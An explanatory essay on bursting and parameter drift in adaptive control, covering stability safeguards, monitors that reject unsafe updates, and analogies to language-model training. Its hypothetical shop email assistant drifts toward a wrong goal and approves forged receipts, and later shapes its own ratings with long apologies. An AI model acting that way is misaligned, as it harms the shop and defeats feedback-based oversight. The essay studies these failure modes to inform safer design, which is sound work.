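In the 1970s and early 1980s, engineers reported adaptive controllers that ran well for a long time, perhaps a week, then oscillated violently and recovered. This is called *bursting*, and a system that recovers from one burst may later fail again in the same way. Bursting also occurred in telephone networks, where adaptive filters cancel the echo on a line. *Bursting in adaptive hybrids* (Sethares, Johnson and Rohrs, 1989) describes long periods of successful cancellation alternating with short periods when the signals oscillate wildly. In Rohrs's earlier simulations, a disturbance pushed a parameter in one direction until the loop failed.

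### Wrong estimates that fit every measurement

Anderson traced bursting to uninformative inputs in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). His later survey illustrates the cause with a plant that follows

ẏ + cy = bu,

where u is the input, y the output and ẏ the output's rate of change. The controller estimates b and c from the measurements, then chooses its feedback as if the estimates, b̂ and ĉ, were correct.

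Suppose that b and c are both 1, and that the designer wants a closed-loop pole at −5, so that disturbances die out like e^(−5t). With feedback of strength K, the pole is at −(c + bK), so the controller sets

K = (5 − ĉ)/b̂.

With correct estimates, K = 4 and the pole is where the designer wants it.

When the input stays constant, the output settles, ẏ becomes zero, and y = (b/c) × u. The measurements then determine only the ratio b/c, so estimates of 1 and 1 fit them perfectly, as do 0.5 and 0.5. If noise raises b̂ alone, the prediction is wrong and the next update corrects it. But noise can also move both estimates in proportion, which leaves the prediction right, so no update moves them back.

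Small random steps can add up to a large change. If noise moves both estimates up or down together by 0.0015 each second, they will typically end up about 1.2 from where they started after a week, which is enough to take them from 1 to −0.2.

| Both estimates | Feedback strength K | Actual closed-loop pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 49 | −50 |
| −0.2 | −26 | +25 |

At −0.2 the ratio is still right, but the loop is so unstable that any deviation doubles about every 0.03 seconds. On the way there, the loop removes disturbances faster than the designer specified, which is as misleading as the shrinking error in Rohrs's simulation. A real plant would probably fail before the estimates reached zero, because K grows without limit as they approach it. For example, with a feedback delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable once the estimates fall below about 0.29.

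The failure produces the data that were missing. When y changes quickly, estimates of −0.2 predict a rate of change with the wrong sign and a fifth of the right size. The prediction errors are large, so the updates move both estimates back towards 1, K returns to about 4 and the signals settle. Once the input is constant again, the estimates can resume drifting.

Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that an adaptive controller can track its reference well without ever learning the right parameters. They consider this essential because a system has to behave safely before it has finished learning. But it also means good tracking is weak evidence that the parameters are right.

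### How varied the inputs have to be

*Persistent excitation* is the condition that rules out such hidden combinations. Let φ be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here u and −y. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α, both greater than zero, such that

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrated from t to t + T, for every starting time t.

Here φφᵀ is the table of pairwise products of the signals, and I is the identity matrix. The condition requires any error in the parameters to affect the predictions noticeably within every window. For a combined parameter error of size 1, the squared effects must add up to at least α. With a constant input, an equal error in b̂ and ĉ changes the prediction in proportion to u − y, which is zero, so the condition fails for any positive α.

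If the input is sin t instead, the output lags behind it, and the condition holds with T = 2π and α of about 0.6. According to Åström's lecture *Adaptive Control*, a constant input to a linear system can generally be used to estimate one parameter, and a sine wave two. A plant with ten unknown parameters therefore needs an input with at least five frequencies. The choice of frequencies also matters, because the output follows a slow sine wave almost as closely as it follows a constant. In the example, a sine wave ten times slower provides about 1/39 as much information per second about the worst-measured combination of parameters.

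Feedback can also make parameters impossible to identify. If a controller always sets u = −ky, the input stays proportional to the output, even when noise keeps both changing. Adding any amount x to the estimate of b and kx to the estimate of the plant's own response then leaves every prediction unchanged. In Åström's simulation of such a loop, the estimates did not converge to the true values.

Engineers can choose the reference signal, but the signals inside the loop also depend on the parameters' starting values. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, showed that a varied reference does not guarantee a minimum speed of learning from every starting point. From some starting points, the errors shrink arbitrarily slowly, and the usual argument for robustness to disturbances no longer applies.

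### Signals that are varied but too weak

A signal can be persistently exciting and still be too weak to prevent instability. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, studied a plant with one unknown parameter and a constant disturbance d. Any constant nonzero reference r is persistently exciting for this plant, because there is only one parameter to estimate. The output can equal the reference only if the parameter estimate is wrong by d/r, so that its error cancels the disturbance. But with the estimate held there, each step multiplies any deviation from the reference by −d/r. With d = 0.5, deviations halve in size at each step if r = 1, but grow by 25% per step if r = 0.4.

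The loop behaves well when the reference is larger than the disturbance. When the reference is smaller but has the same sign, bursts may occur and then fade into a regular oscillation. When the signs are opposite, the bursts may continue indefinitely, and from some starting points the parameters grow without limit. España and Praly proved some of these results and inferred the rest from simulations. They also noted that a controller meant to hold a plant near zero normally works with small values of both r and d, so a slight change in either can move it from one regime to another.

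A burst in their system begins with the output growing rapidly. The signals soon become much larger than the disturbance, and the updates bring the parameter back into the stable range. The output then shrinks, and the parameter begins to drift slowly towards instability. The first three stages are very short, but the drift can last a very long time.

Tsakalis (1997) argued in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that bursting comes from the objective of finding the parameters that best fit the data, rather than from the choice of learning algorithm. He proved that bursting can happen to any algorithm in a broad class, defined mainly by two properties. The algorithm learns the right parameters when the data are informative and free of disturbances, and it learns at a finite speed.

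His proof constructs a disturbance that makes wrong parameters fit perfectly. Suppose the output is the input times an unknown number whose true value is 1. The input alternates between 0.01 and −0.01 for a long time, while a disturbance adds four times the input to the output. Every measurement fits a value of 5, so the algorithm learns 5. If the disturbance then stops and the input rises to 1, the prediction is wrong by 4, which is 100 times the size of the earlier disturbance.

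A disturbance one-tenth the size could cause the same parameter error if the input were also one-tenth the size, though a simple gradient rule would take about 100 times as long to learn the wrong value. The size of the burst therefore depends on the later input and on how wrong the parameters can become, not on the size of the disturbance. This is a worst case, since real disturbances seldom match the effect of a different plant so closely. But Tsakalis showed that unmodeled dynamics or slow changes in the plant can have the same effect.

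His simulation of a full control loop alternated between 85 time units with a weak reference and a disturbance, and 15 units with a strong reference and no disturbance. During each weak phase, the estimates drifted to values that made the undisturbed loop unstable. Each strong phase then began with a large burst, and the bursts did not die out over time.

### Stopping the updates, or probing

Åström's suggestion to switch off learning when signals are uninformative also applies to bursting. A *dead zone* does roughly this by ignoring errors below a threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, it made the bursts much smaller but left a larger steady error. España and Praly add that a dead zone may fail if the designer doesn't know how large the disturbance can be. Another approach keeps updating the estimates but pulls them towards a fixed prior value, as *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023)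 does for an estimator that drifted while its data were uninformative. Rey, Bitmead and Johnson (1991) found that a similar pull, called leakage, lets engineers calculate limits on the signals during a burst.

Stopping the updates doesn't solve the problem, however, if the plant is changing. If the true parameters drift during a quiet period, a frozen estimate will be out of date when the input becomes informative again, and the error will appear all at once. Tsakalis proved that dead zones can't prevent this kind of burst.

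The alternative is to inject a *probing signal*, a deliberate variation that lets the controller estimate the parameters. In Anderson's plant, adding a small sine wave to the reference would be enough. The output then moves with the probe, so the controller regulates less accurately all the time in order to avoid occasional failures. A noisy plant also needs a stronger probe. Annaswamy and Fradkov give a sufficient condition for signals to stay bounded, which is that the level of excitation exceeds the largest disturbance multiplied by a constant.

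The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum proposed in 1960 that a controller should weigh these costs itself, probing as well as directing the plant. Åström's lecture shows what can go wrong without probing, using a plant with one unknown strength b. A controller that plans only one step ahead sets

u = −b̂y/(b̂² + P),

where P is the variance of its estimate b̂. If b̂ = 1 and P = 0, it corrects the whole error. If P = 9, it corrects only a tenth of it. This is sensible for the next step, but small inputs provide little information about b. If b is also changing, P grows and the inputs become smaller still. A controller that plans further ahead will sometimes use a larger input in order to learn. Calculating the best balance is manageable for one unknown number, but Åström calls the general method very complicated.

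### Goals that the feedback cannot separate

Two goals can be indistinguishable, like the two sets of estimates in Anderson's plant. As long as both goals recommend the same actions in every situation a system meets, feedback on those actions is the same for both. This was the case in CoinRun before the coin moved.

Suppose the shop's email assistant handles refunds. For a year, every customer with a valid claim attaches a receipt, and nobody else does. "Refund valid claims" and "refund anyone with a receipt" then lead to the same decisions and get the same ratings. Even if the assistant starts with the first goal, updates meant to improve its tone or teach it about new products may shift it towards the second. The ratings won't correct this shift, because the assistant's decisions haven't changed.

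Then someone starts sending forged receipts. The assistant approves them all until the shop notices and an update takes effect. From outside, this looks much like a burst, with a long good record, a sudden run of errors, and a recovery once the data become informative. When the forgeries stop, the goals become indistinguishable again.

Control theory shows that such drift is possible, but not how likely it is in a language model. In Anderson's plant, noise moves two estimates along a single line. In a neural network, something would have to move the system between goals without changing its ordinary decisions, and parameters that receive no corrections might stay where they are. Updates made for other purposes are the most plausible cause of such drift, since they change parameters that the refund decisions may also depend on.

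This matters most for the maintenance reading of "substitute", because correction can maintain only what the feedback measures. If two goals produce the same behaviour in every situation the system meets in deployment, a year without complaints is no evidence that it still has the right one. Frequent updates also create more opportunities for its goal to change.

This problem differs from rarity. If one request in 100,000 carries a forged receipt, a system that answers a million requests a day receives ten forgeries a day, and the feedback on them accumulates. Waiting longer or giving those cases more weight will help. If no request distinguishes the goals, another billion of the same kind will not help. Cases like España and Praly's fall in between, because informative data exist but errors outweigh them. If the shop receives ten forgeries and its staff mistake six for genuine receipts,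 the net feedback may favour the wrong goal.

A developer can apply the same remedies. Pausing unnecessary updates limits the drift, but the system then stops adapting to anything else. The developer can also probe the system with cases that separate the goals, such as forged receipts sent to the assistant in a test. Live probes can do harm, since the assistant might pay out real money, and every probe takes staff time to design and judge. The developer has to think of a rival goal before testing for it. The rule of one frequency for every two parameters suggests that larger models need more probes. Nobody could test every direction in which a model with billions of parameters might move, so the probes have to concentrate on differences that would matter.

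### Lookalikes in neural networks

Neural network training runs also fail suddenly after long good stretches, but failures that look alike can have different causes. Even within control engineering, Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* describes a second cause of bursts. The updates carry measurement noise into the controller's parameters, and the resulting random fluctuations can occasionally cause large excursions without a long drift beforehand.

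*Loss spikes* are the best-known example in neural networks. The loss, which measures prediction error, falls steadily for a long time, then jumps, and often recovers. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), Molybog and colleagues studied spikes in four language models with 7 billion to 546 billion parameters. They attributed the spikes to Adam, the optimizer used in all large training runs until then, but warned that spikes reproduced in small models may have other causes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes spikes more specifically to the way Adam scales its steps.

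Adam divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. When gradients become very small, the second average decays, and Adam multiplies any new gradient by a larger number. With the common decay factor of 0.999, this multiplier can grow tenfold in about 4,600 steps. If it becomes too large for the curvature of the loss, each step overshoots by more than the last and the loss rises. The large gradients that follow raise the second average, which shrinks the steps again.

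A similar problem occurs in control engineering with *recursive least squares*, a standard method of estimating parameters that often discounts old data so that it can follow changes. If new data contain no information about some combination of parameters, the old information about it fades without being replaced. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) calls the result estimator windup, and *SIFt-RLS* (2024) notes that the matrix controlling the size of updates may grow without bound. With a discount of 1% per step, the response to new data about the neglected combination grows about 23,000-fold in 1,000 steps.

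The mechanism of loss spikes partly matches that of bursting. In both, the failure builds up during a quiet period, and the large signals that follow end it. But in Anderson's plant the parameters drift between settings that fit equally well, whereas in Adam the step size grows, which is closer to how the X-15's controller raised its gain until the tail surfaces oscillated. Small gradients may also just mean that the model fits its data well, so a loss spike is not evidence that a goal has drifted.

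*Policy collapse* is a sudden loss of performance late in a long reinforcement learning run. The Adam optimizer can contribute to this too. With its usual settings, noisy gradients that keep changing sign typically move a parameter by about a quarter of the learning rate per step. If large gradients that point the same way arrive after a long period of small ones, the steps can reach about 6.6 times the learning rate. This resembles windup, but the aftermath may differ because the failure can make the data less informative. For example, an agent that has forgotten how to walk may no longer reach the situations in which it could relearn the skill.

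Reinforcement learning for language models has a closer counterpart to missing excitation. In a common method, group relative policy optimization, the model produces several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the scores provide no correction. Suppose the model produces eight answers, each scored as right or wrong. All eight scores match on fewer than 1% of prompts when the model is right half the time, but on about 92% when it is right 99% of the time. As the model masters a skill, it therefore loses most of the corrections that would maintain that skill, while updates from other prompts can still change it.

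Other collapses in this kind of training only look like bursting. For instance, the software that generates the answers may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them, so the updates are miscalculated no matter how informative the prompts are. This is more like an error in modelling the plant.

The group method also lacks the recovery stage. A model that gets 99% of its answers wrong produces eight equal scores just as often as one that gets 99% right. Anderson's plant recovers because its failure generates informative data, but a model that has collapsed this far gets almost no correction from the same prompts.

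## Conditions that keep an adaptive loop stable

After discovering drift and bursting in adaptive control, engineers added safeguards to the update rules and worked out what each one guarantees. Most of these safeguards can be written in a line of mathematics, and several closely resemble methods in machine learning. All of them have drawbacks, and all depend on something the designer must know before the controller starts learning.

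### Normalized learning rates

An adaptation gain that is safe for weak signals can be too high for strong ones. *Normalization* deals with this by dividing the learning rate by the size of the input. Gibson and Acharya study a program that predicts a number y from a list of features x, using the learning rate

η = α / (m + |x|²),

where α lies between 0 and 2 and m is positive. Suppose there is only one feature and it jumps to 10. With a fixed learning rate of 0.05, the next update multiplies the error in the program's parameter by 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4. With α = m = 1, the normalized update multiplies it by about 0.01.

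Their Theorem 2 assumes that the features stay bounded and that y is exactly θ*ᵀx, the sum of the features weighted by fixed but unknown parameters θ*. Under these assumptions, the estimated parameters stay bounded, the squared prediction errors have a finite sum, and the prediction error goes to zero.

The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of how far a system is from where it should be, chosen so that it never increases. Here it is V, the squared distance between the estimated and the true parameters. If the prediction error is e, one update changes V by

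ΔV = −α × [2 − α|x|²/(m + |x|²)] × e²/(m + |x|²).

The bracket is positive because α is less than 2, so V falls whenever the prediction is wrong. V cannot go below zero, so its total decrease is finite and the errors must approach zero. The argument holds for any true parameters, so the designer doesn't need to know them. Unlike in the regret proof, the learning rate doesn't have to shrink over time, so the program can still learn quickly after a million steps.

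Theorem 2 makes the strong assumption that there is no noise, and it concerns prediction, where the features do not depend on the learner. *Provably Correct Learning Algorithms in the Presence of Time-Varying Features* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) also covers control loops. It studies a method related to momentum, which carries part of each update over into later ones and is common in neural network training. Changing features can make such methods unstable or weaken their guarantees. Gaudio and colleagues proved stability for a version that normalizes by the current features, and their proof depends on the normalization.

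### Dead zones

A dead zone, which ignores small errors, can have a sharp edge or a gradual one. In the rule from *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019), the parameters change only while the plant is farther than a set distance from its desired path. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) describes a smoother version, which keeps small errors in a vehicle's rotation rate from changing six of the autopilot's gains.

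The threshold is hard to choose. In Rohrs's run with a constant disturbance of 3, a dead zone of 0.2 would have stopped the drift at ky = −7, well before the loop fails at −17. With a disturbance of 8, the same dead zone would not have stopped the drift in time, because the output is still 0.23 when ky reaches −17. The designer therefore needs to know an upper limit on the disturbance. A wide dead zone also leaves larger errors uncorrected.

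### Projection onto a set of allowed parameters

*Projection* confines the parameters to a set the designer has chosen. If an update takes the parameters outside the set, the simplest version moves them back to its edge. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2011) uses a smoother version with an inner and an outer boundary. Inside the inner boundary, updates proceed as usual. Between the two boundaries, projection weakens the outward part of each update, and at the outer boundary it removes that part completely.

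This keeps the parameters inside the outer boundary however large the error becomes. Matsutani and colleagues can therefore bound the parameters first and treat the rest of the loop as a linear system whose coefficients vary within known limits. They prove that all signals stay bounded from any starting state of the plant, even with a bounded disturbance. The proof also covers some unmodeled dynamics, provided that

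4 × βm × βη × θmax × λmax < 1.

Here βη is the strength of the unmodeled dynamics relative to how quickly they die out, and θmax is the largest feedback setting the designer allows. The other two quantities depend on the reference model and on an upper limit for how strongly the plant responds. Doubling the allowed range of settings halves the unmodeled dynamics the proof can tolerate. A designer who makes the range very large to be sure it contains the right settings gives up some protection against unmodeled dynamics.

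The proof also requires the engineer to measure every state of the plant, know which direction the controls push it, and choose a set that contains the right parameters. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection stopped drift in experiments, but that there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the bound. One suggestion is to run several experiments without projection and see how far the parameters move. That may be reasonable on a test stand, but not where drift could do serious damage.

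### Leakage toward a default

Control engineers also call leakage, the pull towards a default value, *σ-modification*. With a default of zero, the update is

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) − η(t)∇ℓ(t) − σ(t)θ̂(t),

where θ̂ is the current estimate, ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss and σ sets the strength of the pull. Gibson and Acharya note that gradient descent produces the same extra term when the loss includes an L2 penalty, a standard way in machine learning to discourage large parameters.

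Suppose noise raises a parameter by 0.01 at each step and nothing in the feedback opposes it. After 1,000 steps, the parameter has moved from 0 to 10. If each step also pulls the parameter back toward 0 by σ times its value, with σ = 0.005, it settles at 2, where the pull of 0.005 × 2 equals the 0.01 increase.

The same leakage also shrinks parameters that were already correct. Suppose another parameter's correct value is 4 and feedback removes 5% of its error at each step. The parameter settles at about 3.6. If the feedback is ten times weaker, it settles at 2, and with no feedback, it loses half its value every 138 steps. Leakage therefore does the most damage to knowledge the system seldom uses, such as how the shop's email assistant should handle a rare kind of complaint.

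Theorem 3 of Gibson and Acharya reduces this cost by switching the leakage off inside a region Θ. It allows a disturbance, so that y = θ*ᵀx + d(t), and makes these assumptions:

- The features are bounded, and the disturbance never exceeds a limit d.
- The true parameters lie in a known, bounded, convex region Θ.
- The learning rate is normalized as before, with m larger than both d and 1.
- σ(t) is zero while the estimate is inside Θ and a fixed positive number when it is outside.

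All signals then stay bounded. With θ̃ for the error in the parameters, the Lyapunov argument comes down to

ΔV ≤ −(α/2) × (θ̃ᵀx)²/(m + |x|²) − (σ(t)/4) × θ̂ᵀθ̃ + c × d²,

where c is a constant. The disturbance can add up to c × d² to V at every step. Without leakage, these additions could accumulate in directions that the features do not reveal. If Θ is a ball around zero, the leakage term reduces V everywhere outside it, and more strongly the further out the estimate goes. Far enough out, it outweighs the disturbance.

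This version does not alter correct parameters but allows drift anywhere inside Θ. If Θ runs from −5 to 5, the parameter in the example drifts to 5 in 500 steps and stays near 5. The theorem does not guarantee that the prediction error goes to zero.

*Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) shows the tradeoff in adding leakage to an adaptive controller. Without leakage, the controller regulated its plant very well, but its estimates grew without bound under a persistent disturbance. With constant leakage, the stability bound contains a term proportional to σ times the squared size of the true parameters, which the designer does not know. This term remains even when the disturbance is zero. Matsutani and colleagues list a variant that multiplies the leakage by the size of the error, so the leakage fades as the error shrinks.

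Such proofs often show only that the plant ends up in some neighbourhood of its target. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, insist that engineers also need to know how large this neighbourhood is. They complain that many papers use "global asymptotic stability" loosely, including some that prove only that the signals stay bounded and the output converges.

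### Frequency limits and slow learning

A model is usually reliable only for slow signals, so engineers can avoid fast reference signals and filter fast signals out of the data used for updates. They can also make the controller learn much more slowly than the plant responds. Annaswamy and Fradkov state a theorem that if the signals are persistently exciting and meet Kokotovic and colleagues' condition on frequencies, the loop is stable for every adaptation gain below some positive limit. The theorem does not give the limit's value, which depends on the plant.

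Filtering discards information about fast errors and adds delay, while a controller that learns slowly cannot keep up when the plant changes quickly, as in the X-15's final dive. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* that a higher learning rate reduces errors sooner but can push actuators to their limits and excite unmodeled dynamics.

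An actuator at its limit can also cause incorrect updates. When the controller commands more than the actuator can deliver, the learning rule adjusts its parameters to correct an error they didn't cause. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a remedy that calculates the shortfall, estimates how much of the error it caused, and uses only the rest to update the parameters. This works from any starting state if the plant is stable without control. For other plants, the guarantee covers only a limited range of starting states, because a controller with limited strength can't always stabilize an unstable plant.

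### Small, checked changes of controller

Keeping the parameters within limits does not ensure that the next controller will suit the plant. Anderson points out in his survey that a model can be accurate under one controller and wrong under the next. He illustrates this with two plants that look alike at low gain but behave very differently at a gain of 100.

A pair like this is easy to construct. Let the model be 1/(s + 1), and let the real plant have two additional lags of 0.03 seconds:

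1/((s + 1)(0.03s + 1)²).

With a feedback gain of 1, the main closed-loop pole is −2 for the model and −2.1 for the plant, so data from normal operation hardly distinguish them. With a gain of 100, the model's pole is −101 and its errors vanish almost at once, but the plant is unstable and its oscillations double in size about every 0.3 seconds. An adaptive controller that had learned the model from low-gain data might well choose the higher gain, because the model predicts excellent performance there.

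An engineer can catch errors in the model by changing the controller in small steps and checking the model after each one. Collecting more data at low gain would help little. At a gain of 10, the model predicts that the output will rise smoothly to its new value, but the plant overshoots by nearly 10%. This overshoot reveals the missing lags while the loop is still stable, so the engineer can correct the model before going further.

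In this example the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 71, so a gain of 100 is not possible with this kind of controller. Anderson argued that an adaptive algorithm should be able to report that a goal cannot be achieved. Otherwise it may keep adapting towards a controller that would destroy the plant.

Deployed AI systems face a similar problem when their responsibilities change. If the shop's email assistant has always passed difficult refunds to staff, its ratings are weak evidence of how it would decide them alone.

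### A monitor that rejects updates

Small steps can still be dangerous if they come too quickly. Ng and Kim (2004), in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, give an example with two controllers, each stable on its own. The plant has two state variables. At each step, both controllers shrink each variable by 10%, but one also adds ten times the first variable to the second, while the other adds ten times the second to the first. If the controllers alternate, the variables amplify each other and the state grows about a hundredfold every two steps.

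Ng and Kim therefore put a monitor between the learner and the plant. The plant is linear, and the monitor knows its equations. When the learner proposes a new controller, the monitor calculates how a disturbance would change over a window of N steps if the plant used the new controller for the last step, the last two steps, and so on up to all N. It accepts the controller only if every possible disturbance would shrink by at least a fraction ε in each case. Otherwise the plant keeps its current controller.

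They prove that the plant's state then stays bounded under any bounded disturbances, as long as the first controller is stable and every controller the learner proposes has bounded gains. The learner itself can be anything, including a neural network, a program with a bug or an adversary.

This is a remarkably general result, although the bound itself can be enormous. It is

largest disturbance × N(1 + ψ)^N / ε,

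where ψ limits how much the loop can amplify the state in one step. For the two alternating controllers, Ng and Kim used N = 150 and ε = 0.1, and ψ is at least 10. The guaranteed limit is then more than 10^159 times the disturbance. In their simulation, the state remained small. The monitor achieved this by letting the learner switch controllers only about once every 140 steps, which amounts to separating the time scales. They also proved that if a learner chooses from a finite set of stable controllers and switches slowly enough, a monitor with a long enough window will accept all its proposals.

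The second experiment simulated a Boeing 747 with two sensors whose reliability changed over time. A learning program estimated how noisy each sensor was, and standard software used the estimates to design the controller. On rare occasions an update overshot and made an estimate negative, although noise levels can't be negative. The software then produced a controller that ignored the sensors, and the simulated plane went into growing oscillations. With the monitor in place, the plane kept its previous controller and stayed stable.

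Ng and Kim argue that testing alone could not replace such a guarantee, because showing convincingly that 100 aircraft can fly safely for 10,000 hours would take a million hours of flight tests. But the monitor's calculations are only as accurate as its equations. When the true plant is unknown, Ng and Kim suggest checking each proposal against a set of possible plants, though the computation this takes can grow exponentially with N. The monitor also checks only stability, so it would accept a controller that holds the plane steady on the wrong course.

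### Adaptive control in flight

Adaptive control returned to aircraft after the X-15 crash. Annaswamy and Fradkov list its use on unmanned platforms including JDAM, a kit that turns unguided bombs into guided ones, and the X-36, a tailless research aircraft.

Flight tests of neural networks have had more mixed results. Emami and colleagues describe a programme that NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 with a modified F-15B fighter. The first flights used networks whose parameters were fixed in advance. In 2003 the networks began learning in flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of what they learned. From 2006, a network that learned online helped control the plane directly. It improved pitch control in tests of structural damage. In tests of faulty control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations that involved the pilot.

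The engineers then changed the network's inputs, which had been too strongly correlated, and added dead zones and a term that shrinks the network's weights. Results reported in 2009 were much better. This is good evidence that the safeguards help on a real aircraft, but it does not show how much each change contributed, because the engineers made several together. In its next programme, NASA aimed for adaptive controllers that engineers could understand and verify more easily.

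### What the designer must fix in advance

Every guarantee described here rests on something that the designer fixes before adaptation begins.

| Safeguard | Fixed in advance | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | The form of the model | Updates push the wrong way |
| Dead zone | A limit on the disturbance | Drift continues |
| Projection | A set containing the right parameters | The controller can't reach them |
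| Leakage | A default value, sometimes with a region around it | Good settings decay |
| Slow learning | The frequencies at which the model is reliable | The loop becomes unstable at any speed of learning |
| Monitor | The plant's equations and a stable first controller | The monitor accepts a dangerous update |

According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the classical stability proofs also usually require the designer to know the plant's order (roughly, the number of variables in its state), its relative degree, and whether a stronger input moves the output up or down. The plant's zeros must be stable too, because otherwise the controller may hold the output steady while signals inside the loop grow.

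Theorists have relaxed some of these requirements. In 1983 Roger Nussbaum showed how to design a controller without knowing the direction in which its input acts. The controller in effect tries both directions with increasing force. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that such extensions can require persistently exciting signals, much more computation, or very high gains, which make the loop less robust.

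Neural network controllers are harder still. In most of the proofs that Annaswamy and Fradkov review, only the network's last layer learns. They describe an open problem in which a network has trained extensively on one plant, the plant then changes unexpectedly, and new disturbances or unmodeled dynamics appear at the same time. They expect such a loop to be highly prone to bursting. A language model that keeps learning after a distribution shift is in a similar situation.

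### Comparable practices in model training

AI developers use several methods that resemble these safeguards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they often penalize a model for moving too far from a *reference model*, usually a copy made before this stage of training. The penalty works rather like leakage, with the reference model as the default.

A limited guarantee does exist here. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

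(probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/β).

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the reference model. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million times could still rise to about 2%. This limit assumes that training finds the best possible model, and it applies only to prompts on which the penalty acts. Nothing comparable limits how far the model's behaviour can move on other prompts. If the reference model already has the wrong goal, the penalty makes that goal harder to correct.

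*Replay* mixes old training data into new updates. Its closest counterpart in control theory is persistent excitation. For a linear model, stored data that determine every parameter provably prevent the hidden drift that causes bursting, as long as the true parameters stay the same. There is no such proof for large neural networks, and the stored data can only contain situations that someone has already encountered or imagined.

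Staged release resembles changing a controller in small, checked steps. But Ng and Kim's monitor calculates the effect of every possible disturbance, while a developer tests a finite number of cases. Passing those tests is evidence about similar cases but proves nothing about the rest.

Perrier argues in *Out of Control* (2025) that this is why AI alignment needs formal control theory. Red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and similar evaluations provide evidence of safety under particular conditions but don't prove safety beyond them. Perrier proposes dividing an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society, and specifying what developers can measure and control at each. Because AI systems are noisy and hard to predict, the guarantees might establish a high probability of safety instead of certainty.

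One of Perrier's examples shows how much such a guarantee would have to assume. It treats training as a series of controlled, slightly noisy changes to the parameters w, and scores the model's behaviour as

y = cᵀw + noise,

with a known list of numbers c. Control theory can then calculate good updates. But nobody knows c for a language model, and a single c would not describe its behaviour in every situation. Perrier's proposal would at least force developers to write such assumptions down. To prove that updates keep a model's goal within safe limits, they would also have to define those limits for situations the model has not yet met, which means settling part of the goal before any feedback arrives.

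## When a system's behaviour shapes its own corrections

An AI model can change who rates its answers and how they rate them, unlike a cruise control, which can't change the speed its driver has chosen. Suppose the shop's email assistant starts opening every reply with a long apology. Customers who want a quick answer stop writing, so their ratings disappear from the data. Those who stay get used to the apologies and mark down replies without one. The next update treats these ratings as independent evidence of what customers want, although the assistant helped to produce them. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* lists such self-caused shifts among the ways continual learning makes distribution shift worse.

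### How strongly the data respond

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model under these conditions. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The simplest case has one number. Let θ be the default rate, in percent, that the bank predicts for a group of borrowers. Without any surcharge, a percent of them would default, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds ε points through higher interest. Every year the bank retrains by setting its prediction to the rate it last observed:

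θ(t+1) = a + εθ(t).

Let a = 1 and start from a prediction of zero. With ε = 0.5, the predictions run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and settle at 2. With ε = 1.2, they run 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grow by more each year until something outside the equation stops them. Each round multiplies the gap between any two predictions by ε, so the loop settles only if ε is between −1 and 1.

The general theorem covers any number of parameters and uses three quantities:

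- The data are *ε-sensitive* if changing the parameters by a distance of 1 moves the distribution of the data by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is *γ-strongly convex* if it curves upward by at least γ in every direction.
- It is *β-jointly smooth* if its slope changes by at most β when either the parameters or a data point moves by 1.

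If each round finds the exact minimum of the loss on the data that the previous model produced, retraining converges to a single stable point whenever

ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining reduces the distance to that point to at most εβ/γ of what it was. For the bank's squared error, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is 1. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases at or above the threshold in which retraining never settles. They also find such cases below it when the loss isn't strongly convex or isn't smooth. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails.

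Smaller updates help in only some of these cases. Suppose the bank moves only a fraction η of the way to the observed rate each year. The gap to the resting point then changes by a factor of 1 − η(1 − ε). With ε = 1.2 this is 1 + 0.2η, which exceeds 1 for every positive η, so smaller updates slow the divergence but don't stop it. For a traffic app, ε is negative because drivers avoid the roads it predicts will be busy. With ε = −1.2, full retraining produces ever wider swings, but moving halfway leaves only a tenth of the gap after each update. A developer who sees a loop diverging therefore needs to know whether it is overshooting or reinforcing itself before trying to fix it with a lower learning rate.

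Nobody has a value of ε for a chatbot and its users, and neural networks' losses aren't convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops the convexity requirement but makes a stronger assumption about how weakly the data respond to the model.

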